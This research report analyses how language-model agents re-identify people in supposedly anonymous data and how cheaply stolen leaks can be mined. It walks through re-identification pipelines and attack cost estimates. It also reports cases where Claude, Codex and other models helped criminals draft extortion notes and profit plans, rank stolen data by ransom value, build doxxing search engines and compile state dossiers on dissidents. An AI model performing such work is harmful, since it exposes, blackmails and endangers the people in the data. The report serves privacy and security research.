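The 30 rejected names are a reason not to trust a single confident answer. Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove it is right, because a model can make the same mistake every time, as happened with some of the Reddit comments in Desai's tests. Some of the 43 matches may therefore be wrong. A stronger model might also find people that GPT-5.4-mini missed.

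The confirmed share was higher among scientists than among the other groups, and only three of the 43 were creative professionals. The fictional interviews in *AgentDoxx* show a similar pattern, with the systems confidently and correctly naming an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Universities publish their staff's names, fields and papers, which together often fit just one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

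In the fictional interviews, the systems had more trouble finding a person's name than recognizing the right person once it appeared. The best system found a page with the right name for only 53% of the interviews. When the name appeared somewhere in the search results, the systems identified the person 91% of the time. People who rarely appear online therefore still have some protection, however well a model can reason about what they said.

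### Anthropic's reply

Li contacted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts. It said it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company changed the dataset's description to make clear that the consent covered raw transcripts. It had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

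An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar case in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* and added that the company had not attributed any response to an individual. The spokesperson also said Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

Participants' consent to publication answers the charge that Anthropic published private conversations without permission. It is a weaker answer to the re-identifications, because someone can agree to publication without realizing that a stranger could identify them. Li notes that the interviewer told participants in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", but that wording comes from a different group's script, so it does not show what the scientists expected.

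Some of the scientists had good reason to want anonymity because they expressed doubts about their own technical skills, criticized collaborators, or described uses of AI that might break a journal's or employer's rules. Others who cannot be identified today may become identifiable when their current projects are published.

### Chatbot conversations

Ko and colleagues also tested ChatGPT logs from a group connected with their team. From 1,916 sessions, a model chose 30 conversations that raised privacy concerns, leaving out those mostly about fixing code or grammar. The researchers masked names, e-mail addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 conversations to an agent that could search the web and combine clues from several conversations.

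The agent identified one person by starting with a large set of candidates who matched a rough location and an affiliation. It used the person's role and research topic to narrow the set to a particular field or group, and hints about publications to narrow it to a few people. It then chose among them by comparing events mentioned in the chats with public career histories.

Ko's team could check this answer better than the AOL matches because it knew who belonged to the group. The agent named a member, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. But the team did not know which member had written which conversation, so the agent could have named a colleague of the real author, since colleagues share an employer and often a research topic.

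The agent identified one person from 30 conversations, a success rate of about 3% per conversation. Because the conversations came from at most 12 people, it identified at least one in 12 of those it could have found. Neither figure is a good estimate for the public, since the group was small and its members' work left traces online.

Chat logs may reveal more about a person to an attacker than search logs do. Someone who types "knee pain" into a search engine reveals very little, but a chatbot may ask how the injury happened, and the user may answer with a date, a place and a sport. Any direct identifiers in a stolen chat history will also be unmasked.

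### Names from phone locations

The CNIL's researchers had to look up phone owners by hand, but Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave the whole job to LLM agents in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around their true homes and workplaces, because using a real location dataset would have meant identifying people without their consent. They added invented leisure stops, gaps and measurement errors, modeled on data from a real broker.

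The system first finds where a phone is usually located at night and during the working day, and converts these locations to addresses. It then checks the home address in the Swiss register of buildings. It can continue to a full identification if the home is a single-family house, but may stop if it is a large apartment block. Next, it searches directories and public registers for people at the address, and looks for independent evidence, such as a company page that places the same person at the workplace. If the evidence is too weak at any stage, the system stops without giving a name.

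The system named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. Those 18 are 42% of the 43 participants, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 58%. Thees and colleagues searched the web themselves and judged that public information was enough to single out 25 participants. The system found 18 of those 25, or 72%. In two of the seven cases it missed, it had found the right name but rated the evidence insufficient. In another two, it identified the right household but not the right member, which still revealed the surname.

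The one wrong name came from a false match between a person and an address. In another case, the system got the house number wrong and identified the wrong household. A stalker or debt collector who trusted such a result would go to the wrong person's home.

The CNIL team named 7 of 20 phone owners (35%) by hand, so the agents' 42% is not much more accurate. But the agents processed all 43 cases in a day without human help. Both rates are far higher than in an earlier study, which named 9 of 172 drivers (5%). Thees and colleagues attribute that low rate partly to the tools of 2007. The study relied on a single telephone directory, which had no entry for 43% of the addresses the drivers gave.

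People in the Swiss sample were probably easier to re-identify than average. Thirty-three participants appeared by name on a company website, 32 had a LinkedIn profile and 19 were in a public residential register. About half lived in single-household buildings, which would be unusual in a large city. Real location data might be noisier, which would make addresses harder to find. But it would also include genuine visits to clubs, churches and sports grounds, which an attacker could compare with membership lists or local news.

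### Court rulings

In the best-known failed attempt, reported in *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested language models on 7,673 anonymized rulings by Switzerland's highest court. Only the court knew who the people were, and it agreed to check a limited number of guesses. Two small models trained on legal texts identified the same single person, and the other models identified nobody.

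This attack was much weaker than those of 2026, because the models had no web search and could use only what they had memorized in training. The researchers tried GPT-4, the strongest model, on only 50 rulings. It kept replying that the person's name was not in the text, which may have been a refusal. The same model recovered at least part of the name in 71% of masked Wikipedia biographies, whose subjects are much more likely to appear in training data than a typical defendant.

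Models did better when they had something to search. Nyffenegger and colleagues had manually identified the people in seven rulings, using newspaper reports. They put about 1,700 articles into a searchable collection and gave GPT-4 the five passages closest to each ruling. GPT-4 then identified five of the seven people, but only one by full name. It missed the two that the researchers had found easiest to identify.

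Even this test gave the model a lot of help. The researchers had collected about 100 articles for each case, partly by searching for the names they already knew, so the collection was sure to contain the answers. A real attacker would spend most of their effort finding those articles. Search agents can now attempt this, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with one.

The 2023 result still influences how experts see the risk. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites it as evidence that the risk is currently low for well-anonymized Swiss rulings, while acknowledging that it could grow. The result is good evidence that models could not identify defendants from memory in 2023, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent that can read newspaper archives could identify them.

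Researchers had found weaknesses in the anonymization of Swiss rulings before language models were available. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* describes a University of Zurich project that collected 122,218 Supreme Court decisions published between 2000 and 2018. Nyffenegger's group writes that what appears to be the same study identified companies by matching medical terms in rulings with public sources, a narrower result than the headline suggests. That method works for disputes over medicines but would be useless for most criminal cases.

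### Medical notes

Doctors' notes are harder to anonymize than a table of diagnoses because they describe people's lives. In the United States, a hospital can follow the Safe Harbor rule, which lists the kinds of identifier to remove. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the rule was designed for tables and doesn't account for how the remaining details relate to a patient's identity. They report that they could still re-identify individual patients from notes that had been through this process.

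De-identification software can also miss identifiers. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) found that a model with instructions tailored to one institution recovered protected details that the usual software had missed and that were also absent from the reference annotations used to grade such software. A tool can therefore get a perfect score and still leave in the name of a clinic, which might identify a patient when combined with a rare diagnosis and a date.

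An outsider may still struggle to put a name to a medical note, because patients rarely publish the dates of their operations the way scientists publish papers about their projects. Someone with other records to compare, such as a hospital employee, an insurer or a thief with a second stolen file, poses a greater danger. A patient who has described the same illness online is also easier to identify.

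*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out that the risk remaining after de-identification is hard to quantify. The review therefore also considers the secure data environments where British researchers work with de-identified clinical notes, which have controls that do not depend on the wording of the text. Those controls no longer protect patients once someone steals the notes.

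### From individual cases to a rate

These attempts show that agents can identify people in real records, but not how often agents would succeed across a whole leak. Ko and colleagues make this point about their own cases. Researchers can confirm a match only if the person has left enough public evidence, so they cannot tell whether the others are safe or just impossible to check.

The published figures can't simply be adjusted, because the studies' methods bias them in both directions. Choosing long search histories and scientists with publications makes re-identification look more common than it is, while refusals, small models and strict rules for accepting a match make it look rarer. The 3.4% from *AgentDoxx* is the closest to a rate because it covers an entire release, but it depends on one small model, and there was no list of correct answers to check it against.

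A better estimate would need records drawn at random and someone who could check the names. If an agent identified 3% of the people in a sample of 1,000 such records, that estimate would be accurate to within about one percentage point. A company that still knows whose records it released could run this test without revealing the names. After a theft, the company that lost the data would often be the only one able to check the agent's answers, and it would have little reason to publish the results.

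## The cost per person, and how a leak's value changes with age

Even an accurate method threatens few people if each attempt costs more than it brings in. Carlini and colleagues express this in a simple formula for criminals who want money:

$$\text{Value} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of preparation}$$

Preparing an attack, for example by finding a flaw in a program and writing software to exploit it, costs about the same however many people use the program. Criminals therefore prefer attacks that work on millions of victims without adjustment. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, fits this pattern because nearly everyone wants their files back. Threatening victims over what their files contain might earn more, but someone would first have to read the files.

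The main remaining expense in exploiting an old leak is reading it, because someone else stole the data years ago and copies are often free. Suppose one person in 100 would pay $200 in response to a personalized threat, which is an average of $2 for each person in the file. If a clerk on $20 an hour needs 15 minutes per person, reading costs $5 and the criminal loses $3 per person, so a bigger file only increases the loss. If a model can do the reading for a cent, the criminal makes $1.99 per person, or almost $2 million from a file of a million people. Cheap reading could therefore let attackers study each victim closely and still reach millions of them.

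The $2 profit per victim is only an illustration, and the real figure is the hardest number in the formula to measure. In a November 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Carlini argues that nearly everyone has something a blackmailer could use, such as an affair or a lie on a résumé. That is plausible if the blackmailer has the contents of a person's whole computer, but a shop's customer table probably contains no secrets about most of its customers.

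### What reading and searching cost

In May 2025, Carlini's group published the costs of searching the Enron archive for passwords and similar strings. A standard scanner could do it for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The model found about 300 more passwords, so each extra one cost roughly 20 to 33 cents. The paper gives a slightly higher break-even point of 40 cents per password, and one of $4.48 per credit card number. Both figures assume that weeding out false alarms costs nothing.

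Inferring relationships was much more expensive. Searching the whole archive with the model that found the affair would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total were $3,000, that would be $20 for each of the 150 mailboxes. The paper describes only one secret found by the search.

Recordings cost up to $15 for 680 phone calls, or about 2 cents each. Images cost about a cent each, but the researchers had to process a million of them to find 12 that showed real financial information, which comes to more than $800 for each of the 12.

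The cost of correctly identifying a person is likewise the price of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Li paid less than $0.50 per interview transcript, and each took about four minutes. The 24 transcripts cost less than $12 in total and six led to a match, so each match cost less than $2. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for their web-searching agent. Running it on 338 Hacker News accounts cost $338 to $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 for each of the 226 correct names.

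| Records | Attempts | Correct | Price per attempt | Cost per correct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' interviews (Li) | 24 | 6 | Under $0.50 | Under $2 |
| Hacker News accounts (Lermen and colleagues) | 338 | 226 | $1–4 | $1.50–6 |
| Academics on Reddit (same study) | 25 | 13 | $1–4 | $1.90–7.70 |
| Scientists' interviews (same study) | 33 | 9 | $1–4 | $3.70–14.70 |
| Career advice posts on Reddit (same study) | 36 | 9 | $1–4 | $4–16 |

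If the 50 cents covers only one pass of Li's repeated searches, the true cost was a few times higher. The cost per named person was probably higher too, since not every match identified a single author.

The French regulator's team named seven phone owners by hand in about a day. If one person did all the work at $20 an hour, an eight-hour day would cost $160, or about $23 per name. The Hacker News agent was perhaps 4 to 15 times cheaper, but it worked on different records and its targets were unusually easy to find. If an agent could name only one person in 100, it would cost $100 to $400 per correct name, far more than the manual search.

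### How fast prices are falling

AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example of a faster fall. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a science test in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question, and by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question.

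Other researchers have measured much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that the price of a given quality fell by roughly half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more tokens. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore’s Law*, found that the price of cheap models halved about every 13 months, while the price of top models showed no clear trend.

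These results differ partly because they describe different buyers. A buyer who always wants the best model keeps paying a high price, while one who only needs what last year's best model could do can switch to a cheaper one. A criminal searching stolen mail for affairs is closer to the second buyer. Roodman's figure may still be too optimistic for that criminal. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which estimated a five- to tenfold fall each year, warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere.

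The projected cost depends heavily on which estimate is used. If the Enron relationship search cost $3,000 in May 2025, it would cost about $950 in December 2026 at Zhu's rate of price decline for a given quality, and about $50 at Roodman's.

Agent runs have not obviously become that cheap. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported costs of $0.55 to $1.23 per task for several strong models on its own tests. A price of $1 therefore still seems reasonably low for a capable agent's attempt, although those tasks were not re-identification.

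### A leak of one million people

A leak of a million people's chat histories, averaging 5,000 tokens per person, would contain 5 billion tokens. Willison (2026) lists the price of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, a model that anyone can download, as $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written. At those prices, reading the whole leak would cost $700, and writing a 100-token note on each person would add $27.

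A person reading 250 words a minute would need 15 minutes for each history, or 250,000 hours for all of them. At $20 an hour, that would cost $5 million. The model reads them for about one seven-thousandth of that price, a far bigger saving than the one from using agents to find names. If the histories already include names, the attacker needs no agent, and the total cost is less than a tenth of a cent per person.

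If the histories do not include names, the attacker could run an agent on everyone. Suppose the agent costs $1 to $4 per person and correctly names 1% of them. The attacker could instead have the cheap model pick the 20,000 most promising histories and run the agent only on those. Li filtered the interviews in a similar way, and the table assumes Li's success rate of one in four for the remaining searches.

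| | Agent for everyone | Cheap filter, then agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of filtering | None | About $730 |
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of agent runs | $1–4 million | $20,000–80,000 |
| Correct names | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per correct name | $100–400 | About $4–16 |

The filter misses half of the people the agent could have named, but it cuts the cost by about 98%. A criminal who wants money can settle for the half who are easier to identify. This leaves people with short or uninformative histories fairly well protected, because each successful identification among them still costs hundreds of dollars.

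A better filter might miss fewer people, and even the best models are affordable for this step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, one pass over the million histories would cost about $44,000, or 4.4 cents per person.

Time is not much of an obstacle either. At four minutes each, 20,000 agent runs would take 56 days if run one after another, but about 13 hours with 100 running at once.

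### What the model's bill leaves out

Somebody may have to check the names. At 90% precision, 5,000 correct names come with about 560 wrong ones. If each check takes 15 minutes at $20 an hour, checking all 5,560 costs about $28,000, which is more than the low estimate for the agent runs. A blackmailer might skip the checks, but an insurer or employer acting on the names would have more reason to pay for them.

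Turning a secret into money takes further work. Ransomware gangs can draw on an established trade in tools for collecting payments, whereas a blackmailer with 5,000 different secrets has to make 5,000 different threats believable. Models can write the messages but do not remove every obstacle. Carlini's group had a model operate a bank's website and transfer $500, using about $3 worth of tokens. They note that the bank asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient, so a thief would still need a way around that.

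The formula also omits the risk of being caught, which grows with the number of victims because any of them may go to the police. Suppose each threat has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an arrest. A criminal who threatens 100 people has a 1% chance of arrest, but one who threatens 5,000 has a 39% chance. Cheaper models do not reduce this risk.

These costs don't protect anyone from a stalker or a vengeful former partner, who wants to find one person and doesn't need to make money. A single attempt would cost them a few dollars. They may not need to write a program either, since Li also tried the search by typing requests into ordinary chatbots and found that it worked about as well.

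### How leaks age

Some leaked facts expire. A card number stops working when the bank replaces the card, and a password stops working when its owner changes it everywhere they used it. Addresses last longer. If 10% of people move each year, about 35% still live at the listed address after ten years. Birth dates never change, many diagnoses are permanent, and an affair can remain damaging for as long as the person needs to keep it secret.

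The best-known example is Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Hackers stole its customer records in July 2015 and published them the following month, and blackmailers soon began writing to the customers. In early 2020 the e-mail security company Vade Secure reported a new wave of threats, which included details from people's old accounts and demanded about $1,000 in bitcoin. Customers who had changed their passwords after the leak were still exposed as having joined the site.

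The 2020 threats show that criminals still thought the records were worth using after more than four years, but they don't show how many people paid. The blackmailers did not need a language model, because the stolen tables already linked names and e-mail addresses to membership of the site, so they could use a form letter. A model would help more with an old leak whose secrets are in long messages that nobody has read.

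Criminals also trade in old data, but this is weaker evidence that the data remains useful. *Dead databases and live money*, Streltsov's investigation for the security company Positive Technologies, describes sellers who pass off old public databases as new thefts. One group asked $600 for 21 gigabytes of a Saudi company's data that had been freely available since February 2025. Another seller asked $8,000 for a database already circulating on the messaging service Telegram, and boasted of earning $130,000 in a month.

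Streltsov takes the boast as a sign of substantial profits, but it comes from a seller banned from a criminal forum for passing off old databases as new. The asking prices do not show what anyone paid, and the sellers' need to disguise the data's age suggests that buyers want fresh data. Many databases that criminals had kept private became public in 2025. Criminals sometimes release a database once it has lost its commercial value, so an old leak may become free just as models make it cheaper to read.

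Records without names can also become easier to identify over time. Li expects this for scientists whose projects were still unpublished. A student who was impossible to find when a chat service leaked may later have a staff page, a company or a seat in parliament, and so more to lose. Some outside information disappears as websites close and people delete their accounts, but enough survived for an agent to identify ten AOL users two decades after their searches leaked.

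An old leak therefore grows more dangerous if the cost of using its facts falls faster than their value. Suppose it costs $4 to investigate a person and the result would earn a criminal 10 cents on average. Earnings per dollar spent must rise fortyfold for the criminal to break even. If the cost halves and the information loses 10% of its value each year, earnings per dollar rise by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5) annually, and breaking even takes a little over six years. If the cost falls thirteenfold each year, with the same loss of value, it takes about 18 months.

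With card numbers, however, a thief who waits for cheaper models can end up worse off. If the numbers lose 60% of their value each year while the cost of exploiting them only halves, earnings per dollar spent fall by a fifth annually.

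## Reported use of models on stolen and public data

If these estimates of how cheaply models can read leaked data are right, some criminals should already be using models to read it. AI companies and security firms have documented many people using models on personal data, but in most cases the user had just stolen the data or it was already public. Anthropic has described two cases that involve older leaks, and in both the model's known role was to help write software for searching the records.

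### Freshly stolen data

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum who had Claude analyze infostealer logs. Claude sorted the websites in a victim's browsing data into categories such as social media and games, counted visits to rank the victim's interests, and combined the results into a profile. A criminal with thousands of logs could use such profiles to decide which victims to pursue first. The forum member demonstrated this to other members. Anthropic does not report how many people the member profiled, how old the logs were, or whether anyone used a profile against a victim.

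The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an extortion campaign that may have hit at least 17 organizations in a month. They included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as a ransomware gang would. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that cited each victim's finances, number of employees and industry regulations. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, though the report's summary says some were higher. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

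Claude also wrote what the report calls "profit plans", which listed several ways to make money from each theft. One was to blackmail people whose details were in the stolen files. A simulated plan in Anthropic's report proposes threatening an organization's major donors with exposure and sets a price range for each donor. Carlini's group had predicted this kind of personalized blackmail a few months earlier, but the report gives no sign that the criminal ever contacted a donor.

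Other extortionists use models only after the break-in. The group FulcrumSec, active since about September 2025, gets into organizations by simple means such as exposed passwords and unpatched software. Lawfare, drawing on a report by the company GuidePoint Security, says the group does not need AI to hack but uses it to analyze stolen data and put more pressure on victims. FulcrumSec claims to have breached 25 organizations and taken several terabytes of data. A company that loses that much data can normally hope that the thieves will never find the most damaging files, but not if they can use a model to list them.

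The *FulcrumSec* entry in Malpedia, a reference database on malware and the groups behind it, adds that the group claims to spend months analyzing stolen data before it contacts a victim. If that is true, sorting several terabytes remains slow even with a model's help, perhaps because a person still has to judge which documents would hurt the company most. But FulcrumSec has an obvious reason to exaggerate how carefully it has read the files.

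The most direct evidence comes from an attacker's own records. In 2026 an attacker took over a server and used it to run Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, against other targets. The server's owner copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine and passed them to security analysts. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions and breaches of at least 14 companies. In one session the attacker asked Claude to estimate the ransom value of data from several of the breaches, and Claude ranked the companies by expected dollar amount in a report titled "Goldmine".

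The attacker did not need much skill. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), many of the instructions were vague and left Claude to work out the details. These logs are stronger evidence than a provider's summary because analysts who do not work for an AI company could read the attacker's requests and the models' responses in full. The logs show that the model estimated the value of the stolen data, but not whether its estimates were accurate.

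The thefts in Anthropic's reports had grown much larger by 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes several cases involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They also breached a business software company and began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In a separate spying operation, which Anthropic links to the Russian state, AI extracted and organized hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, some of it exported from victims' mailboxes.

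The ShinyHunters affiliates posted the technology provider's data on a public website to force the company to pay. Anyone could have copied the files while they were up, and any copies will remain in circulation whether or not the company paid. Such extortion adds to the supply of old leaks, even when the extortionists have no interest in the people whose data they post.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to measuring how common data theft is among malicious users. It classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 56% of the accounts, or some 465, used Claude to help take data from compromised computers. The most common use, at 69%, was developing tools for an attack, nearly always malware.

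The study does not count how many of the 465 later had Claude analyze the people in the data. It sorts activity by attack technique using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog, and includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. Someone who downloads an old leak and asks a model to find the secrets in it has not broken into anything, so the study could easily miss them.

### Old leaks

The September 2026 report describes the clearest case involving old leaks. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

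The activist then built a search engine for exposing people. It combined the newly stolen files with tens of millions of rows of other data, including national health identifiers and records from breaches of the justice system. Anonymous sites on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their location, let visitors search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Someone's political opinions from a file stolen that spring could appear beside a health identifier from an earlier breach.

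Anthropic calls this one of its clearest cases of AI-assisted programming in a mass attack on privacy and stresses that one person built the whole platform. The report does not say how old the earlier breaches were, how many people used the sites or whether anyone the sites exposed was harmed.

The other case involves one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, also French-speaking, who ran a shop for stolen payment cards. The shop's software combined several sets of breached French records into a searchable service. One set held about 400,000 records from a telecom or internet company, with bank account details. Anthropic does not say whether the operator had collected the records from older leaks or stolen them recently, so it is less certain that this case involved old data.

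In both cases the model seems to have saved more programming than reading. To search many breached tables at once, someone has to write software that loads each table, converts phone and identity numbers to a common format and ranks the results. The activist's platform did all of this. Criminals ran searchable collections of breached records before language models existed, so Claude did not make such a service possible, but it probably let one person build it faster. The finished search engine could presumably keep running without a model.

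Neither account describes a model searching old messages for secrets or identifying people in anonymous records, the uses that worry researchers most. At most two of the cases documented by Anthropic and the security firms discussed here involve old leaks, and none involves re-identifying people in an old anonymous dataset. These counts might be higher if they included the criminal uses of AI reported by OpenAI, Google and police forces.

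### Public data and private groups

Governments and their contractors appear far more often in the evidence on profiling named people. They already know whom they want to watch, so they need neither a leak nor a re-identification method. The September 2026 report describes several such operations:

| Operation | People targeted | Work done with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Actor linked to Iran | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Building and running a tool that added public information to an existing list of targets |
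| China-based religious affairs desk | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Compiling files on scandals and other possible leverage |
| Units linked to Iranian security agencies | Opposition and diaspora accounts | Analyzing 155,216 tweets and naming 39 accounts |
| China-based recruitment operation | Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling people from messages in more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels |

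The religious affairs desk is the clearest example of AI removing the labor of compiling files on people. Its targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens, and it collected their birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates and social media accounts. Anthropic writes that the unit had once needed many teams of analysts but had shrunk to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The U.S. Supreme Court was concerned about this kind of compilation when it protected rap sheets in 1989, although that case was about the government releasing such files, not building them.

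One office probably can't carefully check thousands of investigations a month, and the agent Chen and colleagues tested put several false facts into a typical profile. A false detail in a state security file could seriously harm someone who has no way of seeing it.

The operation in Syria used messages that people had shared with a few dozen or a few hundred others in chat groups, not with the general public. The operator extracted the messages in bulk, then used Claude to match identities across platforms and pick out people under financial stress or separated from their families. The operator then contacted targets and offered some of them money for information about Uyghur military units. A leaked archive of group chats would contain similar remarks about personal troubles, so this case is probably the best available guide to how a model could be used on one.

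### Private phone numbers from chatbots

Ordinary people can also come across someone's contact details by asking a chatbot. In May 2026 MIT Technology Review published a report by Eileen Guo on people whose phone numbers chatbots had given out. One was a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number. Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student, and two collaborators on how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

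A similar complaint came from Spain in November. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that an engineer received at least eight calls or messages in three months that were meant for pharmacies and other businesses. In both cases, the chatbots had given a real person's number as the contact for an unrelated business. The callers were not looking for the engineer or the developer, so although the chatbots' errors caused a nuisance, they are weak evidence of what a stalker could find.

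In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Matt Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a number that had been correct for many years and then a former home address. Both apparently came from a PDF of a freedom of information request that Novak had sent to a U.S. government agency in 2016. The other four chatbots refused to give the number. When Novak asked ChatGPT for another number in California, it gave one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

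The PDF had been online all along, but few people would have thought to look for it. Its obscurity protected it, much as it protects a conviction in a courthouse file, until one question to a chatbot turned it up. Guo's report raised the concern that chatbots repeat numbers from their training data. In Novak's test, however, ChatGPT seems to have searched the web. If so, removing the number from its training data would have made no difference.

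None of these complaints is known to involve a leaked dataset. Like the state dossiers, they concern public facts that have become easier to find, although the harm is very different.

### What the reports leave out

Most of the cases above come from Anthropic, which can describe only what people do with its own models, so they mainly involve Claude users. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and in its 2026 report it introduces them as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it has found, not as typical misuse. The number of published cases of one kind of misuse is therefore a poor guide to how common it is. A frequent but unremarkable use, such as summarizing a leaked customer table, might never appear in a report.

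Such a use would also be hard to notice. In another of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a Russian buyer used Claude to get around trade controls. Anthropic says this was difficult to catch because each request, such as one for a price quotation, looked mundane. Office workers ask for summaries of e-mails every day, so a request to summarize a folder of them looks equally mundane, whereas malware is suspicious in itself.

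Some users hide their activity by using other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen access keys and mixed its traffic with that of the keys' real owners. Anthropic eventually traced the activity, but it cannot know how many similar users it has missed.

People who run a model on their own computers leave no record with any provider. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found members of criminal forums recommending this to one another to avoid monitoring. Anyone can download the cheap model used earlier to estimate the cost of reading a million chat histories, so a criminal with suitable hardware could do the whole job without a provider observing it.

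A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. On request, the platform would have a language model write an intelligence file on the user of any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the platform because it used models on local machines. Anthropic learned of the system only because the consultant had used Claude for the engineering.

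Another case reached Anthropic through Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, which Anthropic says was secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, probably someone affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance camera records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic would not have known about the request if Moonshot had answered it with its own model. There is no reason to think this was the only such request to a Chinese provider.

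Providers also tend to lose track of a case before anyone is harmed. They may see a user write a ransom note without learning whether the victim paid, or build a search engine without learning who searched it. Victims cannot tell how a criminal prepared a threat. If an Ashley Madison customer received another threat like those of 2020, neither the customer nor the police would know whether the sender had used a model to help write it.

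Outsiders have sometimes doubted the providers' accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets and broken into a small number of them. According to Check Point Research, independent researchers disputed the account because it lacked technical indicators that others could check, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. The September 2026 report includes indicators for many of its cases. Researchers can use these to confirm that an operation existed, but only the provider's logs would show what the model did with the stolen data.

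Criminals' advertisements are even less reliable. Sophos' *AI in the underground* lists a market for stolen corporate data, launched in March 2026, among the products that criminals promote as AI-led or AI-enabled. Sophos did not test the claims, and sellers of stolen data, like other sellers, have an incentive to advertise their products as using AI.

Logs recovered from attackers' machines, as in the OALABS case, avoid some of these problems. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* also draws on a collection of such logs, containing prompts to several companies' tools. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the collection mostly used closed models, which users cannot download, to develop attacks and look for software flaws. But researchers have these logs only because the hackers accidentally exposed them. Careful criminals are probably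 underrepresented, and so is anyone who reads old leaks at home and never accesses another person's server.

### Little use or little visibility

Few reported cases involve old leaks, which could mean that few people use models this way. Companies are more attractive targets than individuals. In the earlier illustration, one person in 100 paid a blackmailer $200. At that rate, a criminal would have to threaten 37,500 people and collect 375 payments to earn $75,000, the lowest demand in the 17-organization campaign. Extorting one company takes a single negotiation and involves fewer people who could go to the police. Criminals who can steal fresh data in hours also have little need to search old files that their rivals already have.

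Such use could equally be common but hard to see. Reading an old leak requires no break-in, no malware and no contact with a victim until the end, so it shows almost none of the signs that providers and security firms look for. It can also be done with cheap models that people run privately. A stalker or an employer who looks up one person in a leak is even less likely to attract attention.

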